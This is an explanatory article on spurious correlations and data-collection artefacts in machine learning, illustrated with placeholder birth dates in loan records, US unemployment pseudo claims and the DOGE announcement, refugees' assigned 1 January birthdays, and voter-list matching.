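# Spurious correlations in training data: placeholder birth dates and other artefacts of data collection

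## What a spurious correlation is and how a model comes to rely on one

A spurious correlation is a statistical association between two things that does not arise because one causes the other, and it may disappear when conditions change. For example, ice cream sales and burglaries rise together in summer because warm weather increases both. Spurious correlations matter in machine learning because a model is a rule that a computer has fitted to past records, and the fitting uses any association that helps predict the outcome, whether or not it is causal.

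Many spurious correlations are artefacts, which are patterns that come from how people collected, stored or labelled the data rather than from the thing under study. Examples include a mark that one hospital puts on its X-rays and a default date that a form enters in an empty box. An artefact can predict an outcome well without causing it. For example, a false birth date on an unemployment claim can be a sign of fraud.

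### Eight loan records

Imagine a lender that takes applications in two ways. At the branch, staff copy the birth date from an identity card. The lender also runs a telephone line for people who need money the same day, where clerks skip the birth date and the software writes 1 January 1900 in the empty field. Eight of its past loans look like this:

| Loan | Recorded birth date | Debt payments as a share of income | Defaulted? |
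|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 March 1971 | 12% | no |
| 2 | 1 January 1900 | 55% | yes |
| 3 | 2 September 1988 | 18% | no |
| 4 | 30 June 1964 | 21% | no |
| 5 | 1 January 1900 | 48% | yes |
| 6 | 9 November 1990 | 15% | no |
| 7 | 1 January 1900 | 61% | yes |
| 8 | 23 April 1979 | 25% | no |

The birth date and the debt share are features, the inputs a model uses to make predictions. The last column holds the label, the outcome the model should predict. The date 1 January 1900 is a placeholder value, entered because the true value is missing, unknown or deliberately hidden. In this file, the absence of a birth date itself predicts default, which statisticians call informative missingness. A program that counts empty fields will not detect the missing dates, because the placeholder fills those fields.

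Missing dates correlate with defaults here because of a confounder, a third factor that influences both the feature and the outcome. The confounder is being short of money. People who are short of money ring the telephone line, which puts the placeholder in their record, and they also default more often. The placeholder is therefore a proxy, a feature that predicts an outcome because it stands in for something else.

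An intervention would show the difference between the two features. To intervene is to change one feature, leave the outcome's other causes alone, and see whether the outcome changes. Correcting the birth date in loan 2 would not make that customer more likely to repay, but halving the customer's debt payments probably would. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, describe a popular view that a relationship is causal if it passes this test. They add that the test usually can't be run in machine learning. The training data is a static snapshot, so nobody can change a value and observe the new outcome.

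Training a model means searching a large family of rules for one with a small average error on the records:

average error = (loss on record 1 + … + loss on record *n*) / *n*

In the simplest version, the loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. The debt rule predicts default when debt payments exceed 40% of income, and the date rule predicts default when the birth date is 1 January 1900. Both rules get all eight loans right, so both have an average error of zero. The average error is calculated only from predictions and labels, not from how a column got its values, so a procedure that minimises it has no basis for choosing the debt rule over the date rule.

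### How training settles on the artefact

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many predictors that score equally well on data from the same source. They examined production-grade systems for images, medical scans, language and health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that sets a model's starting values. The resulting models matched one another on ordinary test data but differed, sometimes widely, on tests of other conditions. Changing the seed alone could change which artefacts a model relied on.

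The choice is often less random than that, because the design of the model and the training algorithm both influence which rule the model learns. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have told them apart in at least three ways: by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned to use position, so its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around. The network was fully connected, which means it treated each location in the image as a separate input. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over the image, could not have used position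 in that way.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives a mathematical account of one such push, towards simple features. In the data it studies, every input is a list of *d* numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they agree. Neither number alone gives any information about the label, so a model has to combine them. The third number, which corresponds to the placeholder date, agrees with the label in most examples (the majority group) and contradicts it in a small share λ (the minority group).

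The proof tracks a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the network's weights in small steps, each based on a fresh batch of examples. The weight on the third number grows exponentially fast and soon dominates. By then the network classifies the majority group with confidence, and confident correct answers contribute little to the next adjustment, so learning slows before the network has picked up the real rule. As *d* grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority group and zero on the minority group, even though the network trains on about as much data as it would need to learn the real rule if the third number carried no information.

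The theorem assumes that λ shrinks towards zero as *d* grows, so it covers only extreme correlations. For a fixed λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the real rule but also keeps the spurious feature. Their network is also tiny by current standards. The theorem describes a mechanism, and other algorithms may behave differently.

A model can come to rely on an artefact even when the data contains a better predictor. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) used artificial data with a complex feature that always matched the label and a simpler, spurious one that matched it only partly. Networks trained with SGD relied heavily on the simple feature, while those trained with Adam, a widely used alternative that scales each weight's adjustment separately, made more use of the complex one and scored higher on test data. Researchers call complex, reliable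 features like this one core features. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) treats this arrangement, in which only the core features predict the training labels perfectly but the spurious ones are easier to learn, as one of the standard cases in the field.

Sometimes, though, the artefact is the better predictor, and then minimising average error positively favours it. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give a small example with three quantities. A cause X₁ has variance σ². The outcome Y equals X₁ plus noise, also of variance σ². A consequence X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. The linear prediction of Y with the smallest squared error is

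Y ≈ X₁ / (σ² + 1) + X₂ · σ² / (σ² + 1)

When σ² = 10, a model that predicts from both the cause, X₁, and the consequence, X₂, gives them weights of about 0.09 and 0.91. Its average squared error is about 0.91, compared with 10 for a model that uses X₁ alone. But the weights change with σ², to about 0.05 and 0.95 when σ² = 20. Only the model that uses X₁ alone keeps the same weight, 1, in every setting. If something outside the system sets X₂ to a million, the prediction from both variables is off by about 900,000.

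In the loan file, a column counting reminder letters would behave like X₂, because the lender sends the letters after a customer misses payments. Training on that column would be leakage, which means training on information that would not be available when the model makes its prediction. D'Amour and colleagues cite a related case in which a model for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs did not show, so the most accurate model on those photographs has to use the ink. A new patient's photograph would have no ink, because it would be taken before any doctor had judged the lesion.

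### Why the usual test does not reveal the problem

Developers measure a model's accuracy on a held-out test set, which consists of records chosen at random and kept out of training. This exposes a model that has merely memorised its training records, but not one that relies on the date rule. If the lender splits 10,000 loans at random, telephone customers land in both parts, and the placeholder predicts default equally well in both. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point about the stars and moons, where developers cannot tell from any test score whether a model uses position or shape as long as the test images come from the same source as the training images.

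Splitting data randomly into training and test sets can remove evidence that a correlation is spurious. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Its makers took digits from different writers under different conditions, then shuffled them so that the training and test sets held similar mixes. The shuffling discarded information about which patterns hold from one writer to the next.

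If the lender changes its software so that telephone clerks must enter a birth date, the date rule will predict that every customer will repay. The change causes a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The date rule is a shortcut, a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails where the artefact behind it is absent or reversed. An external test, which evaluates the model on data from a different source such as another lender, could reveal the problem in advance, unless the other lender filled its empty fields in the same way.

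Breaking down the score by subgroup can also help, even without new data. Suppose the date rule is right on 1,900 of 2,000 held-out loans, an accuracy of 95%. The other 100 loans belong to telephone customers who repaid and branch customers who defaulted, and the rule is wrong on every loan in both groups. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, is therefore zero. However, someone has to suspect the placeholder before they can sort the loans by it.

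One common name for the problem, "Clever Hans", comes from a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was reacting to involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face. Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, and 2 of 35 when he could not. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces how machine learning researchers adopted the name for models that solve a task through unintended cues, and equates it with relying on a shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that other papers discuss much the same problem under "simplicity bias" or "distributionally robust optimization", and sets out to compare the remedies developed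 under these separate names.

### What researchers mean by "spurious"

The term "spurious correlation" has more than one sense. In one, it means a coincidence in a small sample. The statistician Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, called such a correlation "simply a fluke" that would disappear with longer observation. For example, a column of coin flips has a 1 in 256 chance of matching all eight loan outcomes, so among a thousand such columns about four will match. Calude and Longo proved that very large databases must also contain arbitrary correlations because of their size. Testing on held-out records is a good defence against these coincidences, because a column that matched by luck will rarely match again on new records.

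In another sense the association is real but not causal. Karl Pearson, one of the founders of modern statistics, applied the word to correlations that appear when someone mixes different groups, in a passage reproduced in *Pearson's Shock*. The loan file fits his description. All telephone customers have the placeholder and no branch customers do, so within either group the placeholder cannot correlate with anything. The association appears only when the lender pools the two. More data will not remove it, and neither will a random split. (Statisticians often draw such situations as causal diagrams, with arrows from causes to effects.)

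In machine learning, a correlation is most often called spurious if it will not hold elsewhere or later, which is how Arjovsky and colleagues define it. This sense only partly overlaps with the causal one. In Bell and Wang's example, the moon's phase drives both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. Changing the tide would not change the light, so the correlation between them is spurious in the causal sense, yet it is stable enough that brightness could help predict tides. *Spurious correlation, machine learning, and causality* (Moneda, 2021) gives a case that is harder to classify. In Brazilian football news, a player's name is a good clue to which club an article is about. This correlation is not accidental, but it stops holding when the player transfers.

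Stability has a difficulty of its own, which Bell and Wang press: no correlation survives every conceivable change, so anyone who calls one unstable has to say which changes matter. They reviewed 287 machine learning papers and found that researchers seldom define the term causally. They sorted the reasons that papers gave for objecting to a correlation, counting some papers under more than one:

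| Reason for objecting to a correlation | Papers | Share of 287 |
|---|---|---|
| It does not generalise to unseen data | 126 | 44% |
| It is not relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| It is socially or ethically harmful | 80 | 28% |
| A human would not use it for the task | 53 | 18% |
| It is not causal | 12 | 4% |

Two of the reasons for calling a correlation spurious, harm and human-likeness, have little to do with statistics. Online abuse often mentions minority groups, and a filter that learns this association will flag innocent mentions of them. That harm would be grounds for objecting to the filter even if the association never changed. Human-likeness seems the weakest of the reasons. Bell and Wang observe that visual perception varies between cultures, and that developers of medical systems often want a model to outperform doctors, which may mean using patterns that doctors overlook.

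*The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a spurious correlation as an association between a label and an attribute that is "non-predictive" of that label. Taken literally, this is close to a contradiction, since an attribute associated with the label does help to predict it. The survey itself explains that models pick up spurious attributes because these are more immediately predictive in the training data than the core features are. "Non-predictive" makes sense only as a claim about a wider set of conditions than the training data, and the definition doesn't state those conditions. In the loan file, the placeholder date is a perfect predictor. Calling it spurious relies on knowledge of the telephone line and the software, which the file doesn't contain.

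## Fraud records given false birth dates: US unemployment claims

Some US unemployment records were given false birth dates after the claims had been judged fraudulent, whereas the false dates in the invented loan file were in place before anyone knew who would default. According to the Department of Labor, at least one state changed the birth dates on fraudulent claims so that staff could recognise the records later. Federal investigators searching the data for implausibly old claimants then found these records and reported them as possible fraud. The odd dates did indicate fraud, but only because the state had used them to mark claims it had already identified as fraudulent.

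### Why states created pseudo claims

Each US state runs its own unemployment insurance under federal rules. When the Covid-19 pandemic began, Congress added emergency programmes, and the system paid out $888 billion between March 2020 and September 2021. One of the new programmes relied mainly on applicants' own statements that they were eligible. Criminals applied in other people's names, using stolen Social Security numbers. Congress's audit body, the Government Accountability Office, later estimated that 11 to 15% of pandemic unemployment benefits, or up to $135 billion, went to fraud.

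An impostor's claim can also harm the person whose Social Security number was used. If that person later loses a job and applies for benefits, the state's software may find the earlier fraud under the same number and flag the legitimate claim.

The U.S. Department of Labor suggested a remedy in *Identity Verification for Unemployment Insurance (UI) Claims*, a letter to state agencies dated 13 April 2021. Once a state has determined that a claim is fraudulent, it can create a "pseudo claim" and move all the information about the impostor's claim into it. This clears the victim's number and keeps the data for later analysis. The department described the pseudo claim as one option and did not tell states to change birth dates.

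Press accounts have been less precise about the letter's wording and date. Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Overhypes Unemployment Audit Result, Ex-Labor Officials Say* (2025) reports that the department instructed states to create pseudo claims. Sedensky's Associated Press story, *Elon Musk's DOGE is claiming victory after uncovering $382 million* (2025), dates the letter to about two weeks after the relief law of 27 March 2020, which is a year too early. The date affects how much the letter can explain, because half of the period that federal investigators later examined had passed before the department sent it. But states could still have converted older claims afterwards.

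### The inspector general's memo of 2023

The U.S. Department of Labor's independent watchdog, its Office of Inspector General, published findings on unlikely ages in *ETA Needs to Incorporate Data Analytics Capability to Improve Oversight* on 25 September 2023. ETA is the Employment and Training Administration, the part of the department that oversees state unemployment programmes. The inspector general's staff searched state claims data from March 2020 to April 2022 and found $66.5 million in benefits for claimants aged 100 or older and $1.23 billion for claimants under 14. To avoid double counting, they left out claims they had already flagged for other reasons, such as the use of a dead person's Social Security number.

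For the older group, they compared the number of claimants in each state with the number of centenarians in the 2020 census. In 46 states the claimants came to an average of 1.2% of the centenarian population. The other four states were far higher:

| State | Claimants aged 100 or older, as a share of the state's centenarians |
|---|---|
| Michigan | 58.5% |
| Rhode Island | 22.9% |
| California | 21.1% |
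| Georgia | 18.8% |
| Average of the other 46 states | 1.2% |

The Office of Inspector General called the payments potentially fraudulent but acknowledged that some could be legitimate. It also said that some of the children might be real workers whose employers were exploiting them, and cited a recent rise in child labour cases. These explanations all assume that the recorded age is that of a real person, either the claimant or someone whose identity the claimant had stolen.

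The department had already offered a different explanation in the Employment and Training Administration's *Response to Draft Alert Memorandum* (2023). The agency had contacted Michigan, the state with the 58% figure, though the response does not name the state. The state said that about 90% of these records were pseudo records, which it had given much older birth dates to make them easier to identify. By this account, the payments had gone to impostors the state had already caught, and the birth dates served only to mark the records.

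The inspector general answered that the department had supplied no evidence for the 90% figure. Even if the figure was right, the remaining claims would equal 5.9% of Michigan's centenarians, almost five times the average elsewhere. The department also said it had already told the inspector general about the pseudo records, but the inspector general said it first heard of them in the reply to the draft.

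The inspector general's arithmetic is fairly sound. The 5.9% is a tenth of 58.5%, so it depends on a rounded estimate from the state, but rounding probably does not explain the whole gap. About 98% of Michigan's flagged records would have to be pseudo records to bring the rest down to the 1.2% average. If other states also had pseudo records, their true average would be lower than that, and Michigan's remainder would be even more unusual.

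Still, 5.9% is a much smaller anomaly than 58.5%. The final memo kept the larger figure in its main text and chart and put the department's explanation near the end. That explanation relies on what the state told the department, but it is plausible because it accounts for Michigan being so far above states with many more centenarians.

The pseudo-claim explanation covers much less than the $1.3 billion. It concerns one state, which said it had used older birth dates, not more recent ones. Claimants recorded as under 14 accounted for 95% of the money, and the department did not attribute those records to pseudo claims. It said that fraud using very young or very old people's details had been much easier under the emergency programmes. In the regular programme, states check a claimant's past work against employers' wage records.

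Some of the children's birth dates may therefore belong to real children whose Social Security numbers criminals had stolen. Such a date would help detect fraud, because it would be on the claim from the day the impostor filed it. A date that the state changed after finding fraud would look just as odd in the data but would not have helped detect the fraud.

In its reply, the Employment and Training Administration also reported that a data hub states use to check claims against one another now gives high priority to claims with unlikely ages. This makes sense for new claims, but the agency described no step for excluding pseudo records. If a state submitted those too, the hub could send the state's own fraud findings back to it as new suspected cases.

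### DOGE's announcement in 2025

On 9 April 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group led by the businessman Elon Musk, announced the results of what it called an initial survey of unemployment claims since 2020. It listed $382 million in benefits for people with unlikely or impossible birth dates:

| Recorded birth date | People | Benefits | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
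| Over 115 years old | 24,500 | $59 million | $2,400 |
| Between 1 and 5 years old | 28,000 | $254 million | $9,100 |
| More than 15 years in the future | 9,700 | $69 million | $7,100 |

The Labor Secretary, Lori Chavez-DeRemer, called this "another incredible discovery" and repeated the figures to President Trump at a cabinet meeting. Fox Business' *DOGE finds thousands of fake unemployment claims* reported that the Labor Department had confirmed the fraud. Less than two years earlier, a Labor Department agency had explained in writing that most of the centenarians in one state's data were records of fraud already found.

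States had originally given the data to the inspector general for fraud investigations, often as a condition of federal grants. Bloomberg Law reported that an executive order of 20 March 2025 directed the inspector general to give unemployment information to the Labor Secretary. The next day, the Secretary told the inspector general's office to give the Employment and Training Administration "unfettered access". Former officials and Democratic members of Congress argued that this broke the terms on which states had shared the data. A birth date that state staff understood as a marker could easily look ordinary to analysts who had not worked with the state's system.

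Former officials from both the Biden and first Trump administrations objected to DOGE's reading of the dates. Evermore (2025), who helped lead the department's work on modernising unemployment insurance under President Biden, wrote that the strange dates probably marked known fraud. She explained that data managers sometimes enter dummy values in a field such as date of birth so they can retrieve the records of all known fraudsters together. Andrew Stettner, another Biden-era official, told Bloomberg Law that the findings were not new. John Pallasch, who ran the Employment and Training Administration during Trump's first term, said DOGE had ignored career staff who could have explained the codes.

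None of them denied that criminals had stolen the money, but they objected that states had already found the fraud, so DOGE could not claim to have discovered it. A department spokeswoman responded that there was "clear fraud" in the system, which did not address the objection. DOGE did not explain its method or say whether its cases overlapped with earlier findings. Sedensky noted that DOGE had previously made false claims about Social Security payments to impossibly old people.

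The share of pseudo records in DOGE's figures is unknown. The former officials described a practice they knew of, but none gave a count. Their explanation fits the future birth dates best, since no claimant can have been born in 2041, and Bloomberg Law reported that states used future dates as markers. Ordinary errors could also produce some future dates, for example if software read the birth year "41" as 2041 instead of 1941.

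Schemmel (2025), in *Dem states to blame for most of the nearly $400 million*, reported DOGE's statement that California, New York and Massachusetts accounted for $305 million of the $382 million total. That leaves $77 million, or about 20%, for Michigan and all the other states together. Michigan is the only state for which the department documented altered dates, so the claim that most of the total consists of pseudo records depends on those three states having done something similar. They may have, but nobody has published records that show it.

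DOGE's cases also cannot all come from the inspector general's 2023 list of centenarians. According to Sedensky, that list had 4,895 claims from people over 100, while DOGE counted 24,500 people over 115. DOGE looked at a longer period, and the inspector general's office had left out claims flagged for other reasons, so some of the extra cases may be on its other lists. States may also have created more pseudo records after April 2022. Any of these could explain the difference, but the published figures do not show which does.

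Later audits have not settled the matter. The U.S. Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General commissioned four follow-up audits of its earlier fraud flags, but none concerned age. In one, a contractor examined 168 flagged claimants in ten states, who had received $591,045. The states confirmed 14% of that money as fraud. Another, *COVID-19* (2025), examined claims made under dead people's Social Security numbers. In that audit, 52% of $586,782 was confirmed as fraud, The Dallas Express reported.

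Those percentages can't be applied to birth dates, and the unconfirmed money may not have been paid correctly, because states had not always investigated. But the percentages do show how much the reliability of a flag can vary. The inspector general has since turned to other problems, including $912 million in unspent and unclaimed benefits described in Bloomberg Tax's *Labor Watchdog Finds $912 Million in Unpaid Unemployment Funds* (2026).

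How the federal government counts unemployment fraud matters a great deal to states. In June 2026 the Labor Department threatened to withhold money from states whose governors did not do more about fraud, according to the Washington Examiner's *Labor Department threatens to withhold state funds over UI fraud*.

### An invented example: a model trained on the altered dates

There is no public evidence that any agency has trained a fraud model on pseudo records. But the department recommended pseudo claims partly because they preserve data for analysis, so the following example, which is entirely invented, shows what would happen if someone trained a model on them.

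A state wants a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, to pick out new claims that staff should check. It trains the classifier on closed claims, where the verdict is known. Whenever staff find fraud, they move the claim to a pseudo record and usually change the birth date to 1 January 1900. The impostors themselves had entered their victims' real birth dates, because a wrong date might have given them away. Here are six of the closed claims:

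| Claim | Birth date when filed | Birth date in the training data | Address also on other claims? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 May 1984 | 12 May 1984 | no | genuine |
| 2 | 3 August 1971 | 1 January 1900 | yes | fraud |
| 3 | 27 October 1990 | 27 October 1990 | yes | genuine |
| 4 | 9 February 1966 | 1 January 1900 | no | fraud |
| 5 | 18 June 1979 | 18 June 1979 | no | genuine |
| 6 | 30 November 1988 | 1 January 1900 | yes | fraud |

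The classifier could learn a date rule, which predicts fraud when the recorded birth date is 1 January 1900. It could also learn an address rule, which predicts fraud when other claims use the same address. In its 2021 letter, the U.S. Department of Labor listed shared addresses as a sign of suspicious activity, but warned that people in homeless shelters and domestic violence refuges share addresses for legitimate reasons. The claimant in claim 3 lives in a shelter.

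In the training data, the date rule gets all six claims right and the address rule gets four. If the state had applied the rules on the day each claim arrived, the date rule would have found no fraud and got three claims right, while the address rule would still have got four.

The same thing happens on a larger scale. Suppose the state has 10,000 closed claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and staff changed the birth date on 900 of those. The address rule catches 600 of the frauds and wrongly flags 180 genuine claims. The state then receives 10,000 new claims with the same proportion of fraud:

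| Rule | Accuracy on closed claims | Frauds caught | Accuracy on new claims | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date rule | 99.0% | 900 of 1,000 | 90.0% | 0 of 1,000 |
| Address rule | 94.2% | 600 of 1,000 | 94.2% | 600 of 1,000 |

On closed claims, the date rule is right about 900 frauds and all 9,000 genuine claims. On new claims, it is right only about the genuine ones, because staff have not yet examined any claim or changed any date. Its accuracy on new claims is still 90%, but a program that approved every claim would score the same. Its worst-group accuracy is zero because it gets every fraudulent claim wrong.

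A state that chose its model by accuracy on closed claims would choose the date rule. As with the loan file, a random test set would not expose the mistake. Testing on the most recent year of closed claims, often a good precaution when conditions change, would not expose it either. The dates change when staff reach a verdict, so recent closed claims have the same problem as older ones. The test has to use claims as they stood before the verdict.

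In the loan file, the placeholder was already in the record when the lender had to decide, but in the unemployment example the fraud verdict causes the false birth date. The label has leaked into a feature, and the classifier scores well by inferring the verdict from the birth date.

Michigan's real records would have the same property if the state's estimate is right. A rule that flagged every Michigan claimant over 100 in the inspector general's data would then be correct at least nine times out of ten. Nearly all of those correct flags would repeat decisions state staff had already made.

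The department does not allow automated systems to make fraud determinations, so a false alarm would not immediately become a finding of fraud. But it does allow states to pause payments during an identity check when their own data analysis points to possible fraud. Under the address rule, 180 genuine claimants could have to prove who they are before getting paid. The date rule would flag fewer honest people, though they might include someone whose birth year a clerk had mistyped, and it would miss every impostor.

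Deleting the birth date column might not solve the problem. The department's letter also mentions pseudo Social Security numbers, and if a state took these from a recognisable range, a classifier could learn the range instead. A separate column marking pseudo records would have helped the inspector general and DOGE interpret the dates, but a classifier trained on that column would again have the verdict as an input. The safest training data is a copy of each claim saved on the day it arrived, with only the verdict added later, as the label.

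## Birth dates filled in because the true date is unknown

Many false birth dates exist because a person or program had to fill in the field when the true date was unknown. Unlike the pseudo claims in the unemployment system, these dates do not record a judgment about the person. They still carry information, because some groups are much more likely than others to lack a documented birth date.

### How default dates enter records

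Software produces some placeholder birth dates. Many programs store a date as a count from a fixed starting day. Unix systems count seconds from the start of 1 January 1970, and Microsoft's Access database counts days from 30 December 1899. If a program reads an empty field as zero, it displays the starting day. The displayed date can depend on the time zone, because midnight on 1 January 1970 in Greenwich time was still 31 December 1969 in New York. In a file of living people, a default of 1970 is harder to notice than one of 1899 because it gives a believable age.

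Other default dates come from deliberate rules. OHDSI is an international network of health researchers who convert patient records into a common format, which has a field for the exact date and time of birth. OHDSI's *Themis Issue #93* (2021) sets out how to fill that field when the source is incomplete:

| What the source contains | What goes in the field |
|---|---|
| Year only, and the patient has records from that year | Date of the earliest record |
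| Year only, and no records from that year | 15 June |
| Year and month | First day of the month |
| No time of birth | Midnight |

15 June is a better guess than 1 January because it is wrong by about three months on average, compared with about six. Using the date of a person's earliest record is harder to notice afterwards because it does not give many people the same birthday. A baby born in February who first sees a doctor in October gets an October birthday, so the recorded age depends partly on how soon the family sought care. OHDSI notes that its tools make little use of the field, which limits the effect of these errors.

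### Why so many refugees have a 1 January birthday

Immigration officials often assign 1 January as a birth date to people who have no papers. In MPR News' *Jan. 1 a common birth date for many immigrants*, a spokeswoman for US Citizenship and Immigration Services calls it "the common birth date we assign". Gadeise Gebywe, who fled Ethiopia, was assigned the date in Kenya, where she applied for refugee status. She could not write, so her interviewer suggested 1/1 because it was easy to remember.

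German offices need a full date of birth, but the authorities in countries such as Syria record only the year, according to *Why do many people with a background in migration have their birthday* (Al Sagheer). German officials usually fill in 1 January. *Born on January 1st* (Papangeli and Malichudis, 2021) explains that Greek officials often do the same when they cannot verify a date from documents.

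Papangeli and Malichudis cite a Business Insider report based on US immigration data from 2009, in which 11,000 of nearly 80,000 refugees had a 1 January birthday, compared with about 220 if birthdays were spread evenly. The figure is second-hand, and the two responsible US departments told MPR News that they had no data on how often officials assign the date, so it is only a rough guide.

Al Sagheer cites a count by Germany's federal migration office of about 416,420 people with a migration background, including some 123,000 from Syria, 85,000 from Turkey, 60,000 from Afghanistan and 30,000 from Iraq. The article does not give the year of the data but appears to date from the Covid-19 pandemic. The German count covers a wider group than the American one, including Turkish families who came for work and were never refugees.

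A 1 January birthday is therefore a proxy for country of origin and, less reliably, for refugee status. Suppose a bank has a million customers, including 20,000 refugees, and the share of those refugees with this birthday is the same as the American share. About 2,750 refugees would have the birthday, as would about 2,685 other customers. A customer with a 1 January birthday would then have a 51% chance of being a refugee, compared with 2% for customers in general.

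If refugees at this bank repaid loans less often, perhaps because they had arrived recently and had no steady work, a model given only birth dates could easily learn to give lower scores to everyone with a 1 January birth date. It would then penalise 2,685 people who were not refugees and miss the 17,250 refugees with other birthdays. Deleting the nationality column would not prevent this, but replacing birth dates with ages in years would.

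### How shared birthdays produce false matches

Organisations often use a name and a birth date to decide whether two records belong to the same person. The method relies on coincidences being rare. For two people with the same name and birth year, the chance of sharing a birthday is the sum of the squared probabilities of each day:

*s* = *p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*₃₆₅²

If every day is equally likely, *s* is 1/365. If 11,000 of 80,000 refugees have 1 January and the rest are spread evenly over the other 364 days, then

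*s* = (11,000/80,000)² + 364 × (69,000/80,000 ÷ 364)² ≈ 0.0189 + 0.0020 ≈ 1/48

About 90% of that chance comes from pairs in which both people have 1 January as their recorded birthday. The formula squares each date's probability, so a cluster's contribution grows faster than its share of the group. If half of a group had 1 January, two members with the same name and birth year would share a birthday about one time in four.

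A group of 100 refugees with the same name and birth year contains 4,950 pairs. About 14 of those pairs would share a birthday by chance if birthdays were evenly spread, but about 104 would with the 1 January cluster.

Hassanen Mohamed, who works with immigrants at Lutheran Social Services in Minnesota, told MPR News that some Somali clients had the same first name, last name and birth date. He had heard of employers turning people down because a background check had returned somebody else's record. Mark Cangemi, a retired immigration agent, said that searching for a placeholder birth date could return hundreds or thousands of people.

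### Estimating how many Americans vote twice

The same problem affects American voter lists on a much larger scale. The only personal details that states consistently publish are voters' first names, last names and dates of birth. In the 2012 presidential election, about three million pairs of vote records matched on all three. Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020), in *One Person, One Vote*, estimated how many of these pairs were one person voting twice and how many were two different people.

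They grouped voters by first name, last name and birth year. For each group they calculated

estimated double voters = (*m* − *C* × *s*) / (1 − *s*)

Here *m* is the number of pairs with the same birthday, *C* is the number of possible pairs, and *s* is the chance of a shared birthday. Subtracting *C* × *s* removes the matches expected by chance. The division makes a small correction because *C* also includes the real double votes.

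The estimated number of double voters depends heavily on *s*. Suppose the 100 refugees have become citizens and each has voted once. An analyst who found the 104 matching pairs and assumed evenly spread birthdays would infer about 90 double voters, while the right value of *s* would give an estimate of zero.

Goel and colleagues therefore modelled how birthdays are distributed. American voters are more likely to have been born on weekdays than at weekends, and in autumn than in other seasons. Birthdays also vary with first name: women named June tend to have birthdays in June, and many women named Josefina have theirs on 19 March, the name day for Josefina. For each first name, the researchers combined the birthdays of people with that name in other birth years with the pattern for all voters, then adjusted for the day of the week. They gave the overall pattern the weight of 11,000 voters,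 so it hardly affected the results for Michael, with 1.7 million voters, but strongly affected those for Madeleine, with about 7,000. The model's estimate of double voting was about a quarter lower than an estimate that assumed evenly spread birthdays.

About 14% of the 2012 vote records listed a birthday on the first of a month, compared with about 3% if birthdays were spread evenly. Election officials sometimes enter the first of the month when information is missing, so the researchers dropped all of these records. They also dropped seven states in which unusually many voters shared a name, birth date and address. Many of these matches were probably fathers and sons wrongly recorded with the same birth date.

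This left 104 million votes, with 763,133 matching pairs and an estimated 21,724 double votes. The sample had 19.3% fewer votes than were cast, and a double vote can be detected only if both of its records remain. The researchers therefore divided by 0.807², which gave about 33,000 double voters, or one in 4,000.

The estimate of double voting would have been substantially higher if the researchers had kept the records with first-of-the-month birthdays, although they say they would then have built the model differently. Dropping those records was sensible, but it removed people really born on those days and every naturalised refugee with a 1 January birthday. In scaling the estimate, the researchers assume that the people dropped vote twice at the same rate as everyone else.

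Even one in 4,000 is probably too high, because clerks sometimes credit a vote to the wrong person. Charles Jeter, a North Carolina state representative, appeared to have voted in two states in 2004 because his mother had signed the South Carolina poll book beside his old registration instead of her own. Goel and colleagues calculated that an error rate of 1.3% would explain nearly all the apparent double votes. When they checked Philadelphia's 2010 poll books against its electronic file, they found that 1% of the registrations with no vote in the book had a vote in the file. If that rate held nationally, the estimate would fall to about 10,000 double votes, or one in 13,000. One city's records cannot establish the national error rate, but they make it hard to argue that the true figure for double voting is higher than one in 4,000.

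### What Interstate Crosscheck's matches contained

The Interstate Crosscheck Program pooled registration lists from participating states and flagged every pair with the same first name, last name and birth date. Iowa gave Goel and colleagues its list of 100,140 pairs from 2012. For 34,900 of these, both states knew the last four digits of the voter's Social Security number. Two different people with the same name and birth date would share those digits only about one time in 10,000, so the digits show fairly reliably whether a pair is one person:

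| Registrations used to vote in 2012 | Pairs with the same digits | Pairs with different digits |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 7 | 1,476 |
| Only the one with the earlier date | 2,542 | 1,678 |
| Only the one with the later or an unknown date | 9,430 | 2,581 |
| Neither | 14,008 | 3,178 |
| Total | 25,987 | 8,913 |

About three quarters of the pairs were one person registered in two states, so Crosscheck was fairly good at finding duplicate registrations, but it was very poor at finding double votes. Of the 1,483 pairs in which both registrations had been used, only seven (0.5%) had the same digits. The birthday model had predicted 0.6% for these states without using the digits, so the close match is good evidence for the model.

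In an electorate of this size, common names produce many coincidences even without placeholder dates. The results were very similar when the researchers looked only at states where fewer than 10% of vote records had a first-of-the-month birthday, so placeholder dates were not the main cause.

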